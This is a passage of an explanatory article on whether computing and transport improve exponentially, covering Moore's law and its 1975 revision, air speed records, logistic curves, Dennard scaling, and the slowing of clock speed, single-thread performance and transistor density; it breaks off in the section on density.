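# Do computing and transport improve exponentially? Moore's law, aircraft speeds and how to judge whether a trend will last

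## What does it mean for a technology to improve exponentially?

A technology improves exponentially when some measure of it grows by a constant percentage each year. Computer chips are the best-known example. Forecasters often extend past trends of this kind to predict what machines will be able to do in ten or twenty years, and many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same method. Its reliability depends on how long such trends last, which differs greatly between computing and transport.

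In 1965, a well-known metric (a quantity tracked over time, such as top speed or transistors per chip) was rising steeply in both computing and transport. That April, the engineer Gordon Moore observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling roughly every year. Less than two weeks later, a Lockheed YF-12A, an American military jet, set an air speed record of about 3,330 km/h, more than three times the 1945 record. Components per chip kept growing exponentially for decades, but the speed record for crewed jets rose only another 6%, to 3,530 km/h in 1976, and has not been broken since.

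### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, and its formula is

$$y = a \cdot \exp(rt)$$

where $a$ is the value at the start, $t$ is the time in years and $r$ is the continuous growth rate. The rate $r$ differs slightly from the percentage gained over a year, because growth compounds within the year: $r = 0.10$ gives 10.5% a year.

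The doubling time is the value of $t$ at which $\exp(rt)$ reaches 2, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by $r$, or about $0.693/r$. A metric that doubles every year has $r = 0.693$. One that doubles every two years has $r = 0.347$ and gains 41% a year. The air speed record grew at about $r = 0.063$ between 1945 and 1965, a rate that doubles it every 11 years.

All three are exponential. A quantity that grows by 1% a year also grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 70 years, although in everyday speech people tend to use the word to mean "very fast". The formula also covers falling costs, for which $r$ is negative. Moore expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall to a tenth within five years, which gives $r = -0.46$, or a halving every 18 months.

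Exponential growth compounds, so it can produce very large increases quickly. A quantity that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold in ten years. Moore forecast roughly that much growth for chips, from several dozen components on an economical chip in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975. The aircraft speed record grew much more slowly, but if it had kept its 1945–1965 pace, it would now be near 160,000 km/h, about four times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

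So an exponential trend in a physical quantity has to stop somewhere, and the simplest model with a stop built into it is the logistic curve, the standard form of S-curve:

$$y = \frac{L}{1 + \exp(-r(t - t_0))}$$

Here $L$ is the ceiling and $t_0$ is the inflection point, when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the curve in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food or space. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" means S-shaped) uses another standard example, epidemics. Total cases grow exponentially while almost everyone can still be infected, and level off once few such people remain.

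The mechanism is easiest to see in the growth equation behind the curve, which the textbook publisher OpenStax derives for animal populations:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = r\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

The bracket is the share of the ceiling that remains unused. When $y$ is 1% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is almost perfectly exponential. As $y$ rises, the bracket shrinks and drags the percentage growth rate down with it. At half the ceiling the percentage rate has fallen to half of $r$, yet the amount added per year is at its greatest, because the product of $y$ and the bracket peaks there. That is the inflection point. (The halfway position belongs to the logistic curve specifically. Its lopsided relative, the Gompertz curve, turns at about 37% of its ceiling.)

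The formula for $y$ leads to the same conclusion. Long before $t_0$, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. Dropping the 1 leaves $y \approx L \cdot \exp(r(t - t_0))$, which is exponential growth.

### The logarithmic scale

Equal distances on an ordinary axis represent equal amounts, but on a logarithmic axis they represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of the exponential formula gives $\ln y = \ln a + rt$, a straight line with slope $r$. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) illustrates this with Moore's 1965 graph, where the straight line through his few data points meant a constant growth rate because he used a logarithmic axis.

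The table compares three imaginary technologies that all start at 1,000. The linear one gains 500 a year, and the exponential one doubles every two years. The logistic one has the same $r$ as the exponential one and a ceiling of 64,000. The columns headed "log" give the base-10 logarithm, which is the point's height on a logarithmic chart.

| Year | Linear | log | Exponential | log | Logistic | log |
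|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 1,000 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 3.48 | 4,000 | 3.60 | 3,821 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 3.70 | 16,000 | 4.20 | 12,962 | 4.11 |
| 12 | 7,000 | 3.85 | 64,000 | 4.81 | 32,252 | 4.51 |
| 16 | 9,000 | 3.95 | 256,000 | 5.41 | 51,360 | 4.71 |
| 20 | 11,000 | 4.04 | 1,024,000 | 6.01 | 60,291 | 4.78 |

The logarithm of the exponential technology rises by 0.60 every four years. The logarithm of the linear technology rises by less each time, although the technology itself improves by the same amount every year. When a curve flattens on a logarithmic chart, the yearly gains have therefore shrunk relative to the level already reached, but they may not have shrunk in absolute terms.

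The logistic technology is still within a fifth of the exponential one in year 8, but has only half its value by year 12 and about 6% by year 20. On an ordinary chart, the logistic curve is steepest in year 12, although on a logarithmic chart it has already visibly bent by then.

### Slowdown and plateau

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the growth rate, which stays positive. On a logarithmic chart, the line keeps rising, but less steeply. A plateau is a period of years with little or no improvement, when the line is flat or nearly flat.

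The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts how Moore himself announced a slowdown at a 1975 conference, cutting his forecast from a doubling every year to a doubling every two years. Over a decade, that change reduces the expected gain from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. The slower rate was still far from a plateau. Doubling every two years is the pace that made Moore's law famous, while the air speed record rose by 6% over six decades.

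When people call Moore's law "dead", they usually mean that progress has slowed. The law specifies a doubling every two years, so it fails once doubling takes clearly longer, even if every new generation of chips beats the last. Jonathan Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, writes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing", based on processor data through 2025. He plots the average number of transistors per processor since 1975 against a line that doubles every two years, and the difference between the slopes is the evidence for slowing. People who say that aircraft speed stopped improving mean that it reached a plateau, which is a stronger claim.

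Journalists often use words like "stall" for both. A Newsroom America summary, *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), lists several computing trends as bending or breaking. Among them, transistor density "has slowed", while magnetic storage density "has slowed to a crawl", which is close to a plateau in the sense used here.

A slowdown and a plateau have different consequences for a forecaster. Suppose an application needs chips with a thousand times today's performance. If performance doubles every two years, the application becomes possible in about 20 years, and a slowdown to doubling every three years delays it to about 30. If performance has plateaued, the forecaster can't give a date until improvement resumes. It may resume, since a plateau in the historical record doesn't prove that there is a permanent ceiling.

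### The choice of metric

Whether a technology has slowed, flattened or carried on as before often depends on what one decides to measure.

A record can keep improving after typical products have stopped. A single flight by a single military aircraft sets the air speed record, and very few people have ever travelled nearly that fast. The computer scientist Daniel Reed (2011), in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, points out that the Boeing 747 and the Airbus A380 fly below the speed of sound, just as the older 707 and 727 did, so speed for the ordinary passenger had levelled off while the record was still climbing. Measures of chips also differ in which products they track. Moore counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, rather than on the most crowded chip anyone could build or the average one on sale. Koomey uses the geometric mean of the processors in each year, so one enormous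 chip made for a handful of customers would set a new record but hardly change that mean.

Performance and cost can also follow different trends. Reed notes that after aircraft reached their practical speed limits, engineers turned to carrying more passengers over longer distances on less fuel, and flying became affordable to far more people. The price of a journey therefore improved in the same decades that top speed levelled off. Sometimes users stop wanting more of something before engineers run out of ways to improve it. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium, gives the example of digital cameras. The number of pixels per sensor grew exponentially for about a decade, until buyers had enough of them and began to care about speed and performance in low light.

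A whole system can improve faster than its components. Reed observed in 2011 that the fastest supercomputers were improving more quickly than their processors, largely because builders were installing more of them. He doubted that this could go on for long. Data centres are now growing in a similar way. According to the Newsroom America summary, six of the largest operators are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. Such spending can keep total computing capacity growing quickly even if each chip improves slowly. But budgets and electricity supply limit a trend that depends on buying more parts, and we can infer little from those limits about how small a transistor can get.

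Someone with enough metrics to choose from can nearly always find one that is still rising and claim that the trend never ended. Kelly comes close to this when he writes that Moore's law, "redefined", will never end. A forecast can't fail if its metric can be redefined afterwards, but then nobody can use it to know what to expect. A forecaster therefore has to name the metric beforehand and explain why it matters to the question.

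Comparisons between fields need the same care. Kelly repeats Moore's joke that if air travel had progressed like Intel's chips, a commercial aircraft would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel, but it would be the size of a shoebox. Chips became faster and cheaper largely by shrinking, which commercial aircraft can't do to the same extent because they have to carry passengers.

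### Chains of S-curves

A trend can look like one smooth exponential for decades even though each technology within it follows an S-curve. Engineers improve a design until it nears its ceiling, then a different design with a higher ceiling takes over, and the process repeats. Kelly describes computing power per dollar this way, as a trend that continued through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. If a new technology arrives every ten years with a ceiling ten times higher than the last, the trend grows tenfold per decade and doubles about every three years. The long-run pace then depends on how often new technologies arrive and how much higher their ceilings are, and hardly at all on how quickly each one matures.

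Aircraft speed followed the same pattern for a while. Astral Codex Ten interprets the speed record as a series of three or four generations of technology, each replacing the previous one as it reached its limits. Piston-engined aircraft reached 755 km/h in 1939 and only 855 km/h by 2017, but jets had taken over the record long before then. Nothing replaced the last generation, so the overall record levelled off when that generation did.

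Real data scatter around the trend, so a bend in a graph may not mark the end of a generation. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cautions that short stretches of a long, noisy exponential can look like S-curves that later data don't support.

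## What did Moore's law claim, and what kept it going?

Moore, then head of research at the American chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote his 1965 article to persuade readers that integrated circuits would make electronics cheap. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many components (transistors, resistors and diodes) on one piece of silicon. Moore recalled in *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 interview in Scientific American, that most early chips went into expensive machines such as missiles. His article used the yearly doubling as evidence for his argument about cost.

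### The cheapest chip

Adding components to a chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965.

A simplified model shows how the minimum moves. Suppose that every chip costs the same amount $A$ to make, and that each component adds a small risk $d$ of a fatal defect. With $n$ components, the share of chips that work is about $\exp(-dn)$, and the cost per working component is

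$$c(n) = \frac{A \exp(dn)}{n}$$

which is lowest at $n = 1/d$. A defect risk of 2% per component gives Moore's 50. If engineers halve the risk to 1%, the cheapest chip has 100 components, and each component costs half as much as before. Cleaner manufacturing thus makes chips more complex and components cheaper at the same time. Moore expected both: alongside the tenfold fall in cost by 1970, the cheapest chip would grow to about 1,000 components.

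Moore drew his trend through only five points, covering six years, and extended it ten years ahead. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*, drawing on research by the museum curator David Laws, identifies the Fairchild products behind those points as a single transistor from 1959 and chips with 7 components in 1962, 18 in 1963, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965. The increase from 7 to 58 in three years is just over three doublings. Sixteen yearly doublings from the single transistor give 65,536, close to the 65,000 Moore forecast for 1975.

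Moore checked that such a chip was physically plausible. With the manufacturing tolerances of 1965, engineers could already fit about 250,000 components into a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He called the rate "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term. Others had made higher predictions. According to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Harry Knowles of the electrical company Westinghouse predicted in 1964 that a single wafer (the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips) would hold 250,000 logic gates by 1974. Moore, who was in the audience, thought this was ridiculous.

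### The revision of 1975

The forecast held up well, and Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, named it Moore's law. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) then asked where the growth had come from. He estimated how much larger chips had become and how much finer their lines were, and attributed the remaining growth to "circuit and device cleverness". The table adds the number of doublings each factor represents.

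| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 |
| All three multiplied | about 65,000 | 16.0 |

Cleverness, the largest factor, mostly meant filling more of the chip with working components and less of it with wiring and insulation. Those gains had to end once components covered the whole surface. The densest memory chip of 1975 was already so tightly packed that Moore expected at most another factor of four from this source.

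He saw no such limit for the other two, larger chips and finer lines. Larger chips depended on reducing defects, which were "not fundamental" and would keep falling as long as reducing them was worth the effort. Lines were about 5 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), and he foresaw no basic problem until they reached one micrometre or less. Larger chips and finer lines had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore forecast a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

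Moore revised his forecast in 1975 after splitting the trend into parts and finding that one of them was about to run out. The five points he plotted in 1965 could not have shown this, because all three parts were still contributing then. He also changed the metric, from the chip with the cheapest components in 1965 to the most complex chips in 1975. Later writers have used "Moore's law" for either one, and for much else.

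Moore attributed the popular version of his law, a doubling every 18 months, to David House, an Intel colleague. House reasoned that computer performance would double every 18 months because the number of components was doubling every two years and the transistors were also getting faster. Many people, including economists who studied computing closely, mistook this for Moore's own claim. Brenner (2001), in *More on Moore's Law*, found two different rates in a single published figure: the line for Intel processors doubled about every 26 months, but the caption gave a doubling time of 18 months. Over ten years, the first rate gives about a 25-fold increase and the second a 102-fold one.

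### Dennard scaling

House's argument depends on transistors getting faster as they shrink, without overheating the chip. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller structures could run faster for the same power per unit area, but he gave no derivation. Robert Dennard's group at IBM supplied one. Dennard (1981) recalled that IBM had set up the group in 1970 to take advantage of expected advances in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers shrink every part of a transistor together.

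The type of transistor in question, the MOSFET, is a switch. A voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow through a channel beneath it. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Let the channel have length $L$ and width $W$, let the insulator have thickness $t$, and let the chip run at voltage $V$. Now divide all four by the same factor $k$. (Engineers also raise the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by $k$, so that the shorter channel still switches off properly.)

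1. **Area.** A transistor takes up an area proportional to $W \times L$, which falls to $1/k^2$ of its old value. The same chip therefore holds $k^2$ times as many transistors.
2. **Electric field.** The field across the insulator is $V/t$. Both numbers shrink by $k$, so the field stays the same and the thinner insulator is under no extra strain.
3. **Capacitance.** The charge needed per volt to switch the gate is proportional to $WL/t$. It falls to $(1/k^2)/(1/k) = 1/k$.
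4. **Current.** The current is proportional to $(W/L) \times V^2/t$. The ratio $W/L$ doesn't change, $V^2$ falls by $k^2$ and dividing by $t$ gains back a factor of $k$, so the current falls to $1/k$.
5. **Delay.** The time to switch is the charge that has to move divided by the current, $CV/I$. That gives $(1/k)(1/k)/(1/k) = 1/k$, and the transistor can switch $k$ times as often.
6. **Power per transistor.** Each switch uses energy proportional to $CV^2$, which falls to $1/k^3$. With $k$ times as many switches per second, power falls to $1/k^2$.
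7. **Power per area.** There are $k^2$ times as many transistors, each using $1/k^2$ of the power, so power per unit area doesn't change.

Take $k = 1.4$, roughly one generation of chips, and an imaginary processor with 1 million transistors that runs at 5 volts and 100 MHz and uses 10 watts.

| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 5 V | 3.6 V | 0.71 |
| Transistors in the same area | 1 million | 1.96 million | 1.96 |
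| Switching speed | 100 MHz | 140 MHz | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 10 µW | 5.1 µW | 0.51 |
| Power of the whole chip | 10 W | 10 W | 1 |

The new chip can perform $1.96 \times 1.4 \approx 2.7$ times as many switching operations per second on the same power. If a generation takes two years and performance rises in proportion to switching operations, performance doubles about every 16 or 17 months, which is close to House's figure.

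The rule depends on lowering the voltage. If the designers had kept the chip at 5 volts while shrinking everything else and raising the speed, each transistor would have used as much power as before, and the whole chip would have needed 19.6 watts. After a few generations, no cooling system could have removed the heat. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives the difficulty of going below about one volt as one of two reasons the rule broke down in the 2000s.

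Moore's law is therefore a claim about how many components fit on a chip, while Dennard scaling is a separate claim about how fast they can run and how much heat they give off. The EEJournal article admits that many of its writer's earlier pieces wrongly attributed the claim about speed and heat to Moore's law.

### Roadmaps and the market

Dennard's rule explains why shrinking transistors was worthwhile, but not why manufacturers managed it on a regular two-year schedule. Much of the regularity came from planning. In the Scientific American interview, Moore said that his law had in one respect become "a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive. The semiconductor industry association drew up roadmaps for staying on the curve, and each company then tried to get slightly ahead.

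A shared schedule matters in chipmaking because no company can advance alone. A chipmaker with a design for smaller transistors still needs lithography machines, materials and testing equipment that can handle them, and other companies have to start developing those years earlier. A roadmap gives all of them the same target date. It also discourages companies from moving too early, since one that is two years ahead may find that its suppliers don't yet sell what it needs. The Chip Letter suggests that the public timetable restrained companies in this way.

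Moore gave an example from Japan. Memory chips had grown from 1 megabit to 4, 16 and 64 megabits, by a factor of four each time. He thought Japanese companies had struggled while the industry seemed to move in random directions. Once they understood the pattern, they could plan for the next step as well as any American company, and they became formidable competitors.

Keeping to the schedule cost money, which came from a growing market. Better chips had new uses, and the sales paid for the research and factories that produced still better chips. Price wars also helped. In the year before the interview, the price of memory chips had dropped by about 80%. A manufacturer that has already paid for its factory loses less by selling cheaply than by shutting down, so the industry kept its plants running and cut prices. Buyers then put more memory into every computer, which Moore said had rescued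 the industry after each slump so far.

### The rising price of each doubling

The growth in chips was steady, but the effort behind it was not. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separated the two with a simple identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the number of "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so that higher salaries don't look like more research. If the growth rate stays constant while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. Doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had about four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years.

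The trend depended on this growth. By the same identity, if the industry went back to its research effort of the early 1970s while productivity stayed at its recent level, growth would be one eighteenth as fast, and a doubling would take 36 years instead of two.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier version of the study, objects to the word "harder". It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which made chips more than 30 million times as dense. The latest doubling therefore added tens of millions of times as many transistors per unit area as the first, with about 25 times as many researchers, according to the earlier version. By that measure, researchers have become vastly more productive, and they look less productive only if we assume that constant percentage growth is normal. This is a fair point about how to define productivity, but it makes little difference to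 a forecast of Moore's law, because the law is itself a claim about percentage growth, and sustaining that growth took an exponentially growing research effort.

Moore described the same change at Intel, where problems that engineers had once handled "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs. Intel's research budget rose from about $1.9 billion to $2.5 billion in one year, and he estimated the whole industry's at $20–30 billion.

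Factories also became more expensive. By 1997, Intel had a $2.7 billion plant in Albuquerque, though people had once worried that only a couple of companies could afford a plant costing $1 billion. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the Intel investor Arthur Rock, factory costs double every four years. If components per chip double every two years and a factory makes the same number of chips, then after four years a new factory costs twice as much but produces four times as many components, so the factory cost per component halves. But a company's sales must grow by 19% a year to keep the price of a factory at a constant share of them.

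Rock's law can't continue indefinitely either. Starting from $2.7 billion in 1997, it would have put the price of one factory near $350 billion in 2025, far above what any single plant had cost by then. Individual machines have become expensive, though. The Chip Letter reports a price of $275 million for the first of a new type of lithography machine that the Dutch manufacturer ASML delivered to Intel.

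### Did computing improve exponentially before the chip?

The causes of rapid improvement probably lie in silicon if it began with the integrated circuit, but something more general about computing may be responsible if it began earlier. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected data on 253 devices, from pencil and paper through mechanical calculators to the computers of 2006. He set the speed of a person calculating by hand to one. He relied mainly on addition speed for early machines and on standard test programs for later ones. He then divided the cost of owning and running each machine by its performance.

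Over the whole period from 1850, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Nearly all of the decline came after the Second World War. The table gives Nordhaus's continuous rates of decline (the $r$ of the exponential formula, with the sign reversed) and the halving times they imply.

| Period | Decline in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than a century |
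| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The statistical break falls in about 1944, when engineers were building computers from relays and vacuum tubes, some fifteen years before the integrated circuit. So fast exponential improvement predates the chip, and it had been going on for two decades when Moore wrote his 1965 article.

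The rapid pace doesn't go back much further. The machines available before the war were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, put the gain over the preceding century at perhaps a factor of ten, or 2.3% a year, roughly the same rate as the economy as a whole. The early data are poor: estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three, and Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940. Errors of that size could change the pre-war rate, but they could hardly hide a halving every two years. This weakens the popular picture, best known from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, of a single trend running from electromechanical machines to microchips. These technologies did follow one another, but the pace of improvement changed abruptly partway through the sequence.

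Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the analysis to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* and found that computation kept getting cheaper, though more slowly after the mid-2010s.

### A target or a fact of nature?

Some accounts describe Moore's law as a target that the industry met because everyone believed in it. The Computer History Museum writes that the prediction became a driving principle of the industry and pushed engineers to deliver a breakthrough every year. Another explanation is that the trend reflected what physics allowed and what manufacturers learned from practice, and would have been much the same if Moore had never published his prediction.

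The order of events counts against the strong version of the first view. Moore hadn't yet drawn his line between 1959 and 1965, so nobody was aiming at it, and the cost of computing had been falling steeply since the 1940s. Filling empty space on the chip had been one source of growth, and when that space ran low in 1975, Moore changed his target of a yearly doubling to fit the technology.

Chip features also had unusually far to shrink. A silicon atom is about a fifth of a nanometre across, so the 5-micrometre lines of 1975 were some 25,000 atoms wide. Engineers could halve that width many times before the size of atoms mattered. For about three decades, under Dennard's rule, each reduction also increased speed without increasing heat. Most industries have no single dimension they can keep shrinking with such benefits.

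The argument that the industry's target sustained the trend rests on how regular the trend was. Physical room and accumulated experience explain why chips could improve, but not why they improved at such an even pace while each doubling needed more researchers and costlier factories. Companies had to decide to pay for these, and they could learn from the roadmaps how much improvement their competitors were planning. Nordhaus's figures offer some indirect support. Between 1965 and 2006, the rate at which computing became cheaper varied more than threefold from decade to decade, while the number of components per chip, which the industry planned around, grew much more evenly. This comparison is only suggestive, because prices are harder to measure than components and Nordhaus could not explain why progress was slow in the 1970s.

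The two views are reasonably compatible if physics determined how far chips could improve and planning determined how quickly. Planning may sometimes have slowed progress, if companies that could have moved faster waited for the agreed date. Nobody knows how fast the semiconductor industry would have improved chips without a timetable, because it had one for most of its history and there is no other such industry to compare it with.

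## Which computing trends have flattened, and how far has Moore's law slowed?

Until the early 2000s, while Dennard's rule held, each new generation of chips had more transistors, ran faster and did more calculations per joule, so it hardly mattered which measure a forecaster followed. Since then, these measures have improved at different rates. Clock speed has barely risen in two decades, while the number of transistors on a processor has kept growing at close to its old rate.

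### Clock speed and the end of Dennard scaling

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture, gives three growth rates for it: less than 15% a year from 1978 to 1986, almost 40% a year from 1986 to 2003, and less than 2% a year after that. Clock speed doubles about every two years at 40% annual growth, but takes 35 years to double at 2%. If the faster rate had lasted, the successor to a 3 GHz processor of 2003 would now run at about 7,000 GHz, whereas the fastest ordinary processors run at 5 or 6 GHz.

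Dennard's rule required designers to lower the voltage with each generation, and two properties of the transistor eventually stopped them. A transistor switches on when its gate voltage passes a certain level, called the threshold voltage, and it switches faster the further the supply voltage is above that threshold. So whenever designers lowered the supply voltage, they also had to lower the threshold to keep the chip from losing speed.

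But a transistor below its threshold still lets a little current through. This leakage current depends exponentially on the threshold voltage $V_t$:

$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_t/S}$$

Here $S$ is the change in voltage that changes the leakage tenfold. It depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. At room temperature $S$ can't go below about 60 millivolts in an ordinary transistor, and 100 is a realistic round number. If a transistor has a threshold of 0.5 volts and designers apply Dennard's rule for three generations, dividing by 1.4 each time, the threshold falls to 0.18 volts and the transistor leaks about 1,500 times as much as before. Leakage was so small at first that engineers could tolerate increases like this for years. But transistors leak even when idle, and by the early 2000s leakage made up a sizeable part of a processor's power use.

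Designers therefore stopped lowering the voltage at around one volt. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 raises power per unit area by 40% if the clock speed stays the same, and nearly doubles it if the clock speed rises by the same factor. Designers held the clock speed steady to limit the heat.

The date of the break depends on what you measure. The textbook uses 2003, when performance growth slowed. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) puts the breakdown of Dennard scaling at around 2006, with a practical clock-speed ceiling near 4 GHz. But it notes that Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004, so Intel's engineers had evidently met the limit by then.

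### Single-thread performance

*The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing* (Hennessy, 2019) breaks down the sources of a roughly millionfold rise in processor throughput over forty years. Clock speed went from 3 MHz to 4 GHz, which is about ten doublings. Putting up to 32 processor cores on one chip added five, running several instructions at once added three or four, and handling wider numbers added two. About half of the doublings came from clock speed, which indicates how much the industry lost when clock speeds stopped rising.

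Extra cores help only with work that a program can split up, so growth slowed most for single-thread performance, the speed of one sequence of instructions that can't be split. The table gives the textbook's growth rates, based on a standard set of test programs, and the doubling times they imply.

| Period | Single-thread growth per year | Time to double | Clock speed growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
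| Before 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | under 2% |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | under 2% |

If performance had kept growing by 52% a year from 2003 to 2018, it would have risen more than 500-fold. At the rates in the table, it rose about ninefold at most.

Between 2003 and 2011, performance grew much faster than clock speed because designers were still finding ways to do more in each clock cycle. A processor can look ahead in a program for instructions that don't depend on one another and run them at the same time. But ordinary programs contain a limited number of such instructions, and searching for them uses power. This source of growth was running low by 2003, so it could not replace rising clock speeds.

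After 2011 the limits of parallel work mattered more. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from $n$ cores when a share $p$ of the work can be split among them:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

If 90% of a program's work can run in parallel, 32 cores make the program 7.8 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

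The last rows of the table need caution for two reasons. Since 2007, the best test results have come from software that automatically spreads some of the work over several cores, so they don't measure only the speed of a single core. The 3.5% rate also covers only a few years, when Intel, then the leading maker of fast general-purpose processors, was years late with its next manufacturing process, so it may reflect Intel's delays as much as physical limits. The fall from 52% is far too large for either problem to explain.

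### Energy per computation

Koomey's law, which Jonathan Koomey proposed, is that the number of calculations per joule of energy doubled about every 1.57 years. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the energy per operation as about 100 joules in the 1940s and a few picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in AI chips such as Nvidia's P100. Going from 100 joules to one picojoule is a factor of $10^{14}$, or between 46 and 47 doublings, which would take 73 years at that rate. The endpoints therefore fit the law well, although an operation on a 1940s machine is hardly the same as one on an AI chip.

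A line between two endpoints also hides any change in slope between them, and Dennard's rule implies that efficiency gains should have slowed once voltage stopped falling. While voltage fell along with transistor size, each generation cut the energy per switch by a factor of $1.4^3$, or about 2.7. With voltage fixed, the factor is only 1.4. If a generation takes two years, efficiency then doubles every 4.1 years instead of every 1.4. Later work on processors at full load found a smaller slowdown, with efficiency doubling about every 2.6 years since 2000. Better circuit and chip design probably made up the difference.

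The same article estimates a floor of roughly 100 femtojoules (a tenth of a picojoule) per operation for conventional circuits. Energy use could therefore fall only tenfold from one picojoule, which would take about nine years at the slower rate. Some arithmetic is already close to the floor. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran a gate-by-gate simulation of a circuit for 8-bit numbers on a recent manufacturing process. One multiplication and one addition together used 246 femtojoules.

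Whole systems still use far more energy than the floor, though. An Nvidia B300 running a small language model used at least 391 times the energy of the arithmetic itself, mostly to move data and run layers of general-purpose software. That figure comes from Manohararajah and Thangarasa, who are designing a specialised chip to compete with the B300 and so have an interest in a large number. Even if the true figure is several times smaller, engineers can still save a lot of energy by moving less data, without improving the transistors.

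### Transistors per processor

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, and by that measure the slowdown is mild. The newest data come from the Processor Database, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released on 17 November 2026. Koomey and Zachary Schmidt collected data on processors and later worked with Neil Thompson's group at MIT (Koomey 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). The graph that Koomey used in October to show that Moore's law is slowing comes from this database. But the graph fits one line to fifty years of data, so it gives an average rate and can't show when growth slowed.

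A rougher analysis, The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), does split the period. Its automated regression on Wikipedia's list of processors from 1970 to 2026 gives a doubling time of 2.12 years overall, 2.08 years for the earlier half of the data and 2.44 years for the later half. Doubling every 2.44 years gives a 17-fold increase over a decade, compared with 32-fold for Moore's two-year doubling.

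The difference between the halves is not statistically significant ($p = 0.16$). If the true rate had never changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. But this is weak evidence that the trend is intact. Recent processors range from tiny chips for watches to very large ones for data centres, and with so much scatter, a real slowdown of this size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

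Our World in Data describes Moore's law as having held for more than half a century. Its data series *Moore's law* (2023), which covers 1971 to 2021, uses the processor with the most transistors in each year, while Koomey uses the yearly average. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the record can keep pace with the law even as the typical processor falls behind.

In 1975 Moore identified larger chips as one of three sources of growth, but manufacturers can't enlarge single chips much further. A lithography machine prints at most about 858 square millimetres at a time, and Nvidia's A100 of 2020 already covered 826. Companies now join several pieces of silicon in one package and count the transistors together. This keeps the number per product rising, but each extra piece costs money, as a second processor would.

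### Logic and memory density

Growth in transistor density, which removes the effect of chip size, has slowed much more. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres. Apple's M1, from 2020, had 16 billion on about 119. Density therefore doubled 19 times in 49 years, or once every two and a half years.

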